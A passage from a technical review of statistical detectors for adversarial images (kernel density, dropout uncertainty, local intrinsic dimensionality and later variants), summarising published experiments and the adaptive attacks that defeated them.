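An attacker can optimise an input directly so that its activations fall in a dense region. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this before Feinman and colleagues proposed their detector. They altered a source photograph so that its hidden activations matched those of an unrelated "guide" photograph. No colour value changed by more than 10 of its 256 levels. In 100 random pairs from ImageNet, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time.

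The altered images' activations looked natural by several measures. In the last hidden layer of one network, the altered image and the guide shared all three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and at least two in 95%. The altered image was also much closer to the guide than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. Sabour and colleagues then fitted probabilistic PCA to the guide's neighbours and concluded from the likelihoods that the altered images were not outliers. They did not test a kernel density detector, but if the guide were among the detector's training images, it alone would contribute nearly the maximum of 1 to the score of an altered image this close to it.

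If an altered image of a truck has the same activations as a natural image of a ship, no score computed from those activations can tell them apart. The altered image may still be very improbable, because the network maps many different images to similar activations. An ordinary density in the last hidden layer therefore does not imply an ordinary density among images.

### Training the features to make density harder to fake

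Pang and colleagues tried to improve the detector by changing how the classifier arranges its features. Ordinary training only rewards a high probability for the true class $y$. Their "reverse cross-entropy" minimises

$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq y} \log F(x)_i,$$

where $L$ is the number of classes. The network learns to give the true class the lowest probability and to spread the rest evenly over the others. Reversing the sign of every logit then makes the true class the most probable. The wrong classes still have nearly equal logits, which confines natural images of each class to a thin region of the feature space. An attacker then has less room in which to find a high density.

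The new training left the CIFAR-10 error rate almost unchanged, at 7.0% compared with 7.1%. It raised the AUC of the density detector against Carlini and Wagner's attack from 95.3% to 98.2%, and from 75.4% to 91.8% when the attack used $\kappa = 10$.

Pang and colleagues also ran the attack with the density penalty. Against ordinary networks, nearly all adversarial images reached the median density. Against networks trained with reverse cross-entropy, 77% of the MNIST images but only 12% of the CIFAR-10 images failed to reach it. The average change to the images rose from 17 to 32 brightness levels per pixel on MNIST, and from 1.3 to 3.9 levels per colour value on CIFAR-10.

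Pang and colleagues argued that people could see these changes and filter out the images. This is plausible for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the average change of 3.9 levels is close to the limit of 4 that Metzen and colleagues used for perturbations people could not see, although some values could change by more than 4. The attack still evaded the detector on most CIFAR-10 images, with about three times the distortion.

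## Uncertainty measured with dropout

Feinman and colleagues also measured how much the prediction changes when dropout switches off random parts of the network. They did this to catch altered images that the density score misses near a decision boundary.

### One network as many

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, often half of a layer, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. At test time, engineers usually keep every unit and scale the weights down to compensate, so the same image always produces the same output.

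*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on at test time. Each pass of an image then uses a different random part of the network, and the spread of the outputs indicates the model's uncertainty.

The justification for measuring uncertainty with dropout comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. After training, this distribution, called the posterior, gives higher probability to weights that fit the data. Networks with plausible weights should make similar predictions on inputs that resemble the training data, but their predictions can differ on other inputs. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for most networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training amounts to approximating the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is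 a model that defines a probability distribution over functions. The approximation is a simpler distribution in which random units are set to zero. Each pass with dropout on is therefore roughly a draw from that posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in 12 steps and passed each image through a network 100 times with dropout on. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. They recommended asking a person to label the two images it labelled 5, because the outputs for those varied so much between passes. A single pass can hide this uncertainty, because softmax may assign a probability near 1 to an input far from the training data.

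Feinman and colleagues turned the spread into a score. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the probability vectors from $T$ passes, then

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|y_t\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\Big\|_2^2,$$

which is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. The detector flags $x$ if $U(x)$ is above a threshold.

Suppose two passes give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each vector has a squared length of 0.82, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared length of 0.5, so the score is 0.32. If both passes give the same vector, the score is 0, even if that vector is (0.5, 0.5), because the score measures how much the outputs differ between passes, not how uncertain each output is. Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes and averaged the variances over the classes instead of summing them, which doesn't affect the ranking of images.

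### What happens past the boundary

Most attacks raised the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 93% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, 94% from the saliency-map attack and 75% from the fast gradient sign method. It was also higher in 83% of images from the basic iterative method when the attack stopped as soon as the image was misclassified.

When the same attack continued well past the boundary, the score rose for only 4% of images. The size of the perturbation doesn't explain this, since only 3.6% of these images had a higher score than their own noisy copies. On MNIST the score rose for 61%, compared with at least 92% for every other attack.

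The one-unit example of trucks and ships suggests why. The boundary was at 5, and an unusual truck had activation 6. Suppose dropout shifts the boundary at random between 4.5 and 5.5. If the attack stops at an activation of 4.9, some passes classify the image as a truck and others as a ship. If it continues to 3.5, every pass classifies the image as a ship, and the image is further from the boundary than the original was.

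In these experiments, the uncertainty score mostly measured closeness to a decision boundary. The network was more certain about nearly all the images that the attack had pushed furthest, although in theory uncertainty should also be high far from the training data. Density fell for 99% of these images, so the detector combining both scores still caught this attack.

### An attack that failed and one that worked

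Carlini and Wagner evaluated density and dropout as separate detectors. For dropout, they used 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 in each probability if only two classes are involved. On MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of fast-gradient and saliency-map images at a false positive rate below 1%.

The dropout score also detected 75% of images from their own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about the detector. The CIFAR-10 result surprised them because most of the other detectors did worse on that dataset. But an attack that looks for the nearest wrong label stops just across the decision boundary, where this score works best.

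To evade the detector, they first reused the combined function that had defeated the detector networks, replacing the detector network's logit with $U(x) - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, the detector would have seemed to withstand a fully informed attacker more than half the time.

The attack failed because $U$ is built from probabilities, not logits, so once again no single constant $c$ suited the whole search.

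Their second attack left $U$ out of the loss altogether. Once the choice of dropped units is fixed, what remains is an ordinary network with ordinary logits. They sampled $K$ such networks, $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and added up the usual loss for reaching the target label:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If an image gets the target label from enough sampled networks, it will probably get it from the ones the defender samples too.

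The networks can agree on the label and still produce a high score. Outputs of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.95, 0.05) favour the same class, but their score is 0.08, four times the threshold. An attacker can avoid a high score by raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$. With two classes, if the target class leads by 5 logits in every network, its probability is above 99% in all of them and almost no variance remains.

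The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level people begin to notice, though evading the density detector had taken slightly more (3.81). On CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.1, the largest figure for any of the ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner called this a fivefold increase, but 1.1 is 6.5 times the 0.169 they reported for the undefended network. A distortion of 1.1 is only about five brightness levels per colour value, and they judged it imperceptible.

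### Why randomness costs the attacker something

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called this the only defence they evaluated that was "not completely broken". Their reason involves transfer, the tendency of adversarial images made for one network to fool another.

Adversarial images often transfer between networks, but an image just across one network's decision boundary may be on the correct side of another's. An attacker who can't see the target network therefore has to distort the image more. On CIFAR-10, transferable images needed about four times the distortion of ordinary adversarial images. Dropout creates a similar problem for an attacker who knows every weight but not which units the defender will switch off, because networks the attacker has never seen must misclassify the image.

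Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker without access to the model's weights by training two models on different subsets of MNIST and using one to attack the other. The adversarial images succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the distortion was increased by 15%, to 4.23. Hiding the weights therefore made the attack only slightly harder, which would normally count against a defence. Carlini and Wagner counted it in dropout's favour because the attack was already nearly as hard with the weights as without them.

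In their earlier transfer test on undefended MNIST networks, the attack needed a distortion of 5.1 to reach a 98% success rate. The dropout attack reached the same rate at 4.23 while also evading a detector. The setups may have differed in other ways, but averaging over many networks may simply produce images that transfer with less distortion.

The dropout detector made attacks harder because an attack had to make many networks wrong in the same way. This doesn't depend on adversarial images being improbable. Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation could do more if someone found a way to stop attacks transferring between networks, and they considered this the most promising direction for future work.

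### Disagreement and hesitation

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compares variance with two other measures of uncertainty, both based on entropy. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely.

The predictive entropy is the entropy of the average output $\bar{y}$. The mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

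$$I = H(\bar{y}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(y_t).$$

If two dropout passes output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the predictive entropy is 0.69 and each pass has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both passes output (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is again 0.69 but the mutual information is 0. Smith and Gal showed that the summed variance, 0.32 in the first case, is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. This gave Feinman and colleagues' score a justification it had lacked.

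The distinction matters for false alarms because a natural digit can be ambiguous. If it could be a 1 or a 7, every dropout pass may give both classes similar probabilities. To test this, Smith and Gal made images halfway between pairs of MNIST digits. Blending the pixels produces two overlapping digits, unlike any training image. Blending the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produces something more like an ambiguous handwritten digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was high mainly for the pixel blends, as it should be if it measures distance from the data manifold.

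Smith and Gal also found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty. Some images generated far from the training data were meaningless to a person, but the network labelled them confidently, one of them as a 2. They suspected that dropout samples only weights near one good solution and misses others that fit the data equally well. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes.

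Mutual information seemed to work better than predictive entropy in their test on photographs of cats and dogs. Against two iterative attacks, its AUC was 66% to 73%, while that of predictive entropy was only 5% to 7%, because the network was nearly always more confident about adversarial images than about natural and noisy ones. Against a single-step attack, mutual information did little better than guessing.

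Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and traced this result to errors. Statistics of the test batch leaked into the predictions, the noisy comparison images were cropped wrongly, and the attack applied softmax twice. A second softmax turns a two-class probability of 100% into 73% and makes the attacker's gradient run through probabilities, the same weakness that had spoiled Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. After they fixed the errors, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Neither the mathematics linking variance to mutual information nor the MNIST blends depend on this experiment.

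### Closer approximations to the posterior

Smith and Gal expected that better approximations of the posterior would make networks harder to fool. Feng and colleagues tested this with four kinds of Bayesian neural network. The most faithful kind used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples from the true posterior if it runs long enough, but HMC requires so much computation that they could use it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

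They mixed equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain images first, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier is right about every natural image and wrong about every adversarial one, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the natural images first scores 12.5%.

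The iterative attack in the table is the basic iterative method with a random start, designed only to cause a wrong label. The two-stage attack then takes another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty.

| Network | Fast gradient sign | Iterative | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 87% | 63% | 60% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 83% | 25% | 27% |
| HMC, FashionMNIST (clothing) | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Dropout, FashionMNIST | 75% | 32% | 29% |
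| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77% | 23% | 20% |

The fast-gradient scores are high partly because that attack left some images correctly labelled. Against the iterative attack, dropout did much worse than random rejection, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade it. Feinman and colleagues' earlier figure of 4% is consistent with this. An attack that keeps raising the loss makes the model increasingly certain of the wrong label, which lowers the predictive entropy. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so disagreement between passes has to shrink as well. If the average output gives one of two classes 99%, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats.

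Feng and colleagues' conclusion that all the methods failed is too strong for HMC. On MNIST, HMC's network labelled fewer than 1% of the attacked digits correctly, so a score of 60% means that its uncertainty still helped somewhat. On FashionMNIST, the score fell below 50%. It is unknown whether a larger HMC network would do better.

These attacks were also allowed to change the image more than Carlini and Wagner had needed to, by an L2 distance of up to 8.4 on MNIST (versus 3.68) and 1.7 on CIFAR-10 (versus 1.1). So the results don't contradict the earlier finding that dropout makes the attacker change the image more.

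Other evidence for the robustness of Bayesian networks had similar problems. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) acknowledged that well-designed attacks easily fool uncertainty-based detectors, but reported that the networks' predicted labels were robust to gradient attacks. Feng and colleagues reran the MNIST experiment with HMC, and accuracy under the iterative attack fell from the reported 97% to 2%. The original code had averaged gradients over the sampled networks, and very large logits had made many of those gradients zero.

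Feng and colleagues then tested MNIST networks on pictures of clothing, which are plainly out-of-distribution, after altering the pictures to lower the networks' uncertainty. On the same scale, the dropout network's detection score fell from 84% to 20%, so it mostly rejected real digits and accepted the clothing. The score for HMC fell to 47%.

### Too uncertain or too certain

The direction in which uncertainty moves can depend on the attack. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested the dropout score on networks that classify electrical recordings from the scalp. On one dataset, detectors trained and tested on the same attack had AUCs of 92% to 99.7% for the fast gradient sign method and 70% to 77% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Detectors trained on the fast gradient sign method and tested on Carlini and Wagner's attack had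 AUCs of 23% to 31%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

For each of the three networks, the two AUCs for Carlini and Wagner's attack add up to about 100%. This would happen if one attack raised the uncertainty and the other lowered it, so that the detector learned the rule backwards. The fast-gradient changes were roughly ten times as large as Carlini and Wagner's, so they probably moved the recordings well past the boundary.

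A larger attack step can also raise dropout uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), the uncertainty for one image rose from 0.22 before the attack to 0.28, 0.43 and 0.56 as the fast-gradient step grew. Some unaltered images that the network labelled correctly also had quite high uncertainty. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found higher dropout uncertainty when false points appeared in data from lidar, a laser distance sensor, and suggested using this uncertainty to detect attacks. Those points were scattered uniformly, so the experiment tests the response to unfamiliar data more than to an attack optimised against the network. Neither result covers an attacker who tries to lower the uncertainty.

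A detector could flag scores that are unusually high or unusually low. Zhou and colleagues allow for both in their batch test, noting that adversarial images may be more or less spread out than natural ones. Their noise statistic assumes that adversarial images tend to lie near decision boundaries. An attacker can evade a two-sided rule if the detector judges one image at a time. If uncertainty is too high just past the boundary and too low far beyond it, it must pass through the normal range in between, and the attacker can choose an image from that range.

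An attacker can also aim for a particular level of uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, start from whatever average prediction the attacker wants, $\pi_A$, and search for the permitted change to the input that minimises

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})$ is the Bayesian model's prediction for the altered input after training on data $\mathcal{D}$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The attack estimates the gradient from random samples of the model, so it works with dropout as well as with more exact methods. To imitate an ordinary, fairly confident prediction of the wrong class, the attacker could set $\pi_A$ to 95% for that class. This fixes the predictive entropy and caps the mutual information at the same value, though a detector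 might still notice an unusual amount of disagreement below that cap.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on a random mixture of attacks, including Feng and colleagues' two-stage method. The paper evaluates the networks on accuracy and the quality of their predicted probabilities, but doesn't measure how well their uncertainty detects attacks.

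## Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how close an image's neighbours are. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) ignores the scale of those distances and measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) argued that the number of neighbours grows faster around adversarial images than around natural ones, and that LID can therefore detect attacks that kernel density misses.

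### From counting neighbours to a dimension

If data points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of points within reach. On a flat sheet the number goes up four times, and in a solid block eight times. In $m$ dimensions it grows as $r^m$, so counting $N_1$ points within distance $r_1$ and $N_2$ within $r_2$ is enough to recover the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(N_2/N_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

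LID applies the same formula around a single point $x$. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. Using $F$ in place of the counts and letting $r_2$ approach $r_1$ gives

$$\text{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of $x$ is the limit of this as $r$ shrinks to zero. If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the result is $m$ at every distance.

Nobody knows $F$ for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample. They used the maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable:

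$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

For four neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the logarithms are −2.30, −1.20, −0.51 and 0. They average −1.00, so the estimate is about 1.0. For neighbours at 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the average is −0.26 and the estimate is about 3.9. A high estimate means that the neighbours are all at similar distances. The estimate can differ from the true dimension, since the second set of distances gives 3.9 even if all four points lie on one straight line.

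### Why an adversarial image might have a high LID

Ma and colleagues considered a natural image that lies on a low-dimensional manifold. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move the image off the manifold, and they expected the altered image to end up just outside it. They argued that some of the altered image's neighbours would still lie on the original manifold but most would not, because an image surrounded by its own class would probably not fool the classifier. The neighbours must therefore come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

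Density can miss this because it depends on how near the neighbours are, not how their distances are spread. Neighbours at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same average distance as neighbours at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, but the first set has an LID of 5.2 and the second an LID of 1.0. Ma and colleagues compared a natural and an adversarial example that had the same kernel density, the same average distance to their nearest neighbours and 50 neighbours each within a fixed radius. The estimated LID was 1.53 for the natural example and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

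The step about neighbours is doubtful for raw pixels, because a small perturbation changes the label but hardly changes which images are nearest. The argument is more plausible in the deeper layers, where the attack has to move the activations towards another class.

Moving a point off its manifold can also raise the estimate, even when all its neighbours lie on that manifold. Suppose a point and its neighbours lie on one line, with the neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Moving the point 0.5 away from the line at a right angle changes the distances to 0.51, 0.58, 0.78 and 1.12, and the estimate rises from 1.0 to 2.2. Moving it only 0.05 gives 1.03. The effect depends on the size of the move relative to the distances to the neighbours, and adversarial moves in pixel space are comparatively tiny.

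### One estimate per layer

To build a detector, Ma and colleagues divided natural images into minibatches of 100. They made an adversarial copy and, like Feinman and colleagues, a noisy copy of each image. At every layer, they recorded each image's activations, found its $k$ nearest neighbours among the natural images in the batch, and computed an LID estimate. They used $k = 20$ for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and $k = 30$ for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 network gave 26 estimates per image, counting the input and operations such as pooling as layers. They then trained a logistic regression on these estimates to separate the adversarial images from the natural and noisy ones.

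On CIFAR-10, the estimates distinguished adversarial images only at the fully connected layers and beyond, and did so best at the softmax output. The table gives the AUC for each attack. The right-hand column is for a LID detector trained only on fast-gradient images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | LID | LID, trained on fast gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 70.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
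| Basic iterative, stopped at the first wrong label | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Basic iterative, run well past the boundary | 98.9% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| Saliency map | 88.9% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 93.8% | 98.9% | 93.3% |

Ma and colleagues took the transfer results as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. The results also suggest that some of LID's advantage came from training on the attack it had to detect. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, LID scored 98.9% and density alone 91.4% when both detectors trained on that attack, but the gap narrowed to 93.3% against 91.2% when both trained on fast-gradient images. With 26 inputs, the regression can overfit to one attack more easily than it can with a single density score.

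The published algorithm also compares each altered image with a batch that contains its own original, which a real defender would not have. It does the same for the noisy copies, so it is unclear whether including the originals made detection easier or harder.

### An adaptive attack that nearly always failed

Ma and colleagues then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it. They took the loss function that Carlini and Wagner had used against the density detector and replaced the density penalty with a LID penalty, computed at the layer just before the softmax. They tested the attack on 1,000 images per dataset. It failed 100% of the time on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN against a detector that used only that layer, and it always failed against the detector that used all layers. They concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective does not make detection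 harder.

The LID paper describes its main goal as characterising adversarial examples rather than defending against them, and says that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined LID anyway, as one of nine methods from the same conference, because a reader might naturally try to use it as a defence. They took the attack's failure rate of nearly 100% as a sign that gradient descent had got stuck. The attack doesn't limit distortion, so a search that worked properly would always succeed, if only by turning the picture into a different natural image.

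Their explanation is that the gradient shows only how to change the distances to the current nearest neighbours, but a low LID may require different neighbours. The earlier one-unit example, with ships at 1, 2 and 3, trucks at 7, 8 and 9 and the boundary at 5, shows how this can trap a search. If an attack moves a truck to 4.9, its nearest neighbours with $k = 3$ are at distances 1.9, 2.1 and 2.9, which gives it a LID of 4.0. The natural images have LIDs between 0.9 and 1.4, so the detector would flag the truck.

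To get a low LID, the attacker needs to move further in among the ships. But the LID is 5.9 on the way, at 4.5, and falls to 2.0 only at 4. In the other direction it drops to 3.7 at the boundary, so a search that follows the LID downhill from 4.9 moves back towards the trucks and stops there. The resulting image is either correctly labelled or still suspicious, and Athalye and colleagues observed both outcomes in their experiments.

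### Ignoring the detector

At an activation of 3.5, the altered truck has a LID of 1.4, which is within the natural range. An attacker can reach this range without considering LID, by continuing past the boundary. Athalye and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, then passed them to two detectors. Ma and colleagues had trained one on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Athalye and colleagues trained the other on fast-gradient images.

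The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% without changing any colour value by more than 0.015, or about four brightness levels. The attacker did not try to evade the detector, but it still accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

A summary table in the same paper instead gives an accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031. The detector flagged about 3% of the images, so counting those as failed attacks would explain the 5% but not the different limit.

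An adversarial image can have a high LID even when the network classifies it with high confidence. Ma and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 99.8% against the iterative method run well past the decision boundary. Those images had moved an average L2 distance of 3.39, whereas a limit of 0.015 per colour value allows at most 0.83. The larger move may have carried the activations past the natural images of the wrong class, as it probably did in the density experiments, and an attacker who knows this can stop earlier.

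Athalye and colleagues said their result raised the question of whether a large LID is a fundamental property of adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks.

### Training on high-confidence images

The detector had learned from images just across the boundary, so a defender could try training it on high-confidence ones too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They trained a separate detector for each confidence setting $\kappa$, using images made with that setting, and one more on a mixture of all the settings. The table shows their results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10.

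| Confidence $\kappa$ | AUC, trained on this setting | Attacks caught, trained on this setting | Attacks caught, trained on all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 94% | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 83% | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 83% | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 83% | 40% | 42% |

The defender in the middle columns knows the exact attack and its setting, but still misses more than half of the high-confidence images. Training on the mixture halved the detection rate for low-confidence images and barely helped with the rest.

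Lu and colleagues also used the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute pixel changes to Carlini and Wagner's loss. Even at $\kappa = 0$, a detector trained on this attack caught only 43% or 65% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, depending on which of the successful images the attack kept.

They concluded that LID has limited ability to characterise adversarial images, but an AUC of 83% is well above chance, so it was still somewhat informative. Part of the low detection rate may come from the threshold. If they trained as Ma and colleagues did, with two natural or noisy images for every adversarial one, the regression would tend to accept borderline images. They did not report the false positive rate. A single logistic regression may also be too simple for a mixture of low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial images, if the two kinds differ from natural images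 in different directions.

A later variant, multiLID, keeps each neighbour's logarithm as a separate feature instead of summing them, so ten neighbours at eight layers give 80 features instead of eight. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) explains that the sum blends information from near and distant neighbours. The separate features could distinguish attacks that the sum cannot, but they also make it easier for the detector to overfit to the attack used in training.

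Lu and colleagues' second experiment used images made to fool a different network. On MNIST at $\kappa = 40$, images made with the elastic-net attack reduced the target network's accuracy to about 2%, and the detector caught only 31% of them. About 68% both fooled the network and passed the detector.

On CIFAR-10, the LID detector in this experiment caught only 1% of the images transferred from Carlini and Wagner's attack at $\kappa = 0$. This result is less damaging to LID than it looks, because the target network labelled 96% of those images correctly, so few of them were successful attacks.

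### Does a larger perturbation mean a higher LID?

Some later work tried to prove the link that Ma and colleagues had argued for informally. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, considered a natural point that an attacker moves a distance $d$ to a new position $b$, which then lies at a greater distance $y$ from some other natural point. With $F$ now measured around $b$, and a small correction $\eta$, they proved that

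$$\frac{\ln\big(F(y)/F(d)\big)}{\ln(y/d + \eta)} \;\le\; \text{LID}(b) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\big(F(y)/F(d)\big)}{\ln(y/d - \eta)}.$$

This is the neighbour-counting formula again, with $d$ and $y$ as the two distances. The bounds are compatible with LID rising as the perturbation grows, but they don't imply it. Weerasinghe and colleagues inferred the rise from the denominators, which shrink as $d$ grows towards $y$. The numerator shrinks too, and if $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the two changes cancel and the ratio stays at $m$ whatever $d$ is.

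The experiment by Weerasinghe and colleagues is better evidence. They moved 50 images from MNIST and 50 from CIFAR-10 along the gradient, and the estimated LID rose with the distance moved. The largest moves were 2.5 times the distance between the image and a fairly close neighbour. Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 probably moves an image a few per cent of that distance at most. Weerasinghe and colleagues noted that their bounds become numerically unstable for very small moves, but they expected attackers to need larger ones. That may be true of someone corrupting training data, but it isn't true of someone fooling a trained image classifier.

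### Speech, and a rise without an attacker

LID can also rise for harmless reasons. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) measured it in all 12 layers of two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. They compared adversarial noise with ordinary noise of about the same energy. When the noise was as strong as the speech, background babble raised the overall LID in wav2vec 2.0 by 7.5, while an attack aimed at the transcription raised it by 6.2. They therefore warned against assuming that only attacks raise LID.

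The pattern of the estimates across layers was more distinctive than their overall level. A logistic regression on the 12 estimates separated attacks from ordinary noise with an AUC between 78% and 100%, depending on the model, the attack and the noise level. It did worst on the faintest attacks, which also hardly affected the transcripts. None of the attacks was optimized to evade the detector.

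### The dimensionality of gradients

In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for each image, usually using only the last layer's weights. They predicted that these gradients would have a lower dimensionality for adversarial images, because they expected such images to lie in steep, narrow parts of the loss surface, where gradients have fewer directions to vary in. This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, who measured the dimensionality of activations.

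To test a single image, GradID adds its gradient to a reference set of natural gradients and estimates the dimensionality of the enlarged set. It flags the image if the estimate is unusually low or high. On CIFAR-10, it detected between 92.7% and 100% of images from five attacks, including every image from the Carlini and Wagner attack. On photographs from MS COCO, it detected between 85.4% and 95.3%.

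Two features of the method make these rates less impressive. The thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles for natural images, so about 20% of natural images fall outside them. The loss also depends on the image's true label, which Razmjoo and colleagues' definition assumes is known. In the last layer, the gradient is the layer's input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and much larger for a wrong one. If the experiments followed this definition, the detector had information a defender could use to check directly whether the classifier was wrong.

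True labels are less of a problem in the paper's other setting, where several clients train a shared model and send gradients to a central server. GradID compares the dimensionality of each client's batch with that of trusted data. It identified the malicious clients on SVHN with more than 95% accuracy. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledged that they focused on non-adaptive attacks.

### Vision-language models

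*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied LID to models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space. The paper also tested three other scores, including the average distance to the nearest neighbours. Against attackers unaware of the detector, LID had an AUC of at least 99.3% on five image-classification datasets with one version of CLIP.

They supported the method with a theorem that an adversarial vector is, on average, further from a random natural vector than a natural one is. The derivation assumes an attacker who makes the adversarial distribution as different as possible from the natural one, but an attacker trying to evade the detector would do the opposite. Being off the manifold also doesn't guarantee a greater average distance. If natural vectors filled a straight segment of length 10, a vector at one end would be 5 from the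 others on average, but a point one unit off the middle of the segment would be only 2.8 from them on average.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector, except for the batch of natural images the detector would use for comparison. The attacker changed each colour value by up to 8/255 to disrupt the image's vector and lower the detector's score at the same time. The table shows the AUC for an attack on images from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

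| Model | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack | Neighbour distance, ordinary attack | Neighbour distance, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | 98% | 84% | 100% | 68% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 99% | 32% | 100% | 61% |
| ALBEF | 95% | 72% | 100% | 51% |
| TCL | 91% | 77% | 96% | 51% |

The paper's own figures don't support its claim that GeoDetect is robust and still reliably separates adversarial from clean samples across all models. Detection by neighbour distance fell to roughly chance for two of the models, and LID did worse than chance on one version of CLIP. LID did better on COCO, with an AUC of 84% to 93% under the same attack.

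Even the better figures may overstate the protection. The attack used one fixed weight for the LID term and followed that term's gradient, which Athalye and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to evading detection. The adaptive attack was sometimes easier to detect than the ordinary one. For an attack on ALBEF's combined image and text vectors, LID's AUC on Flickr30k rose from 74% to 90%. Some of the rise may be due to the smaller comparison batches used in the adaptive tests on ALBEF, but an attacker could still have used the ordinary attack.

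## One distance score for unfamiliar and adversarial images

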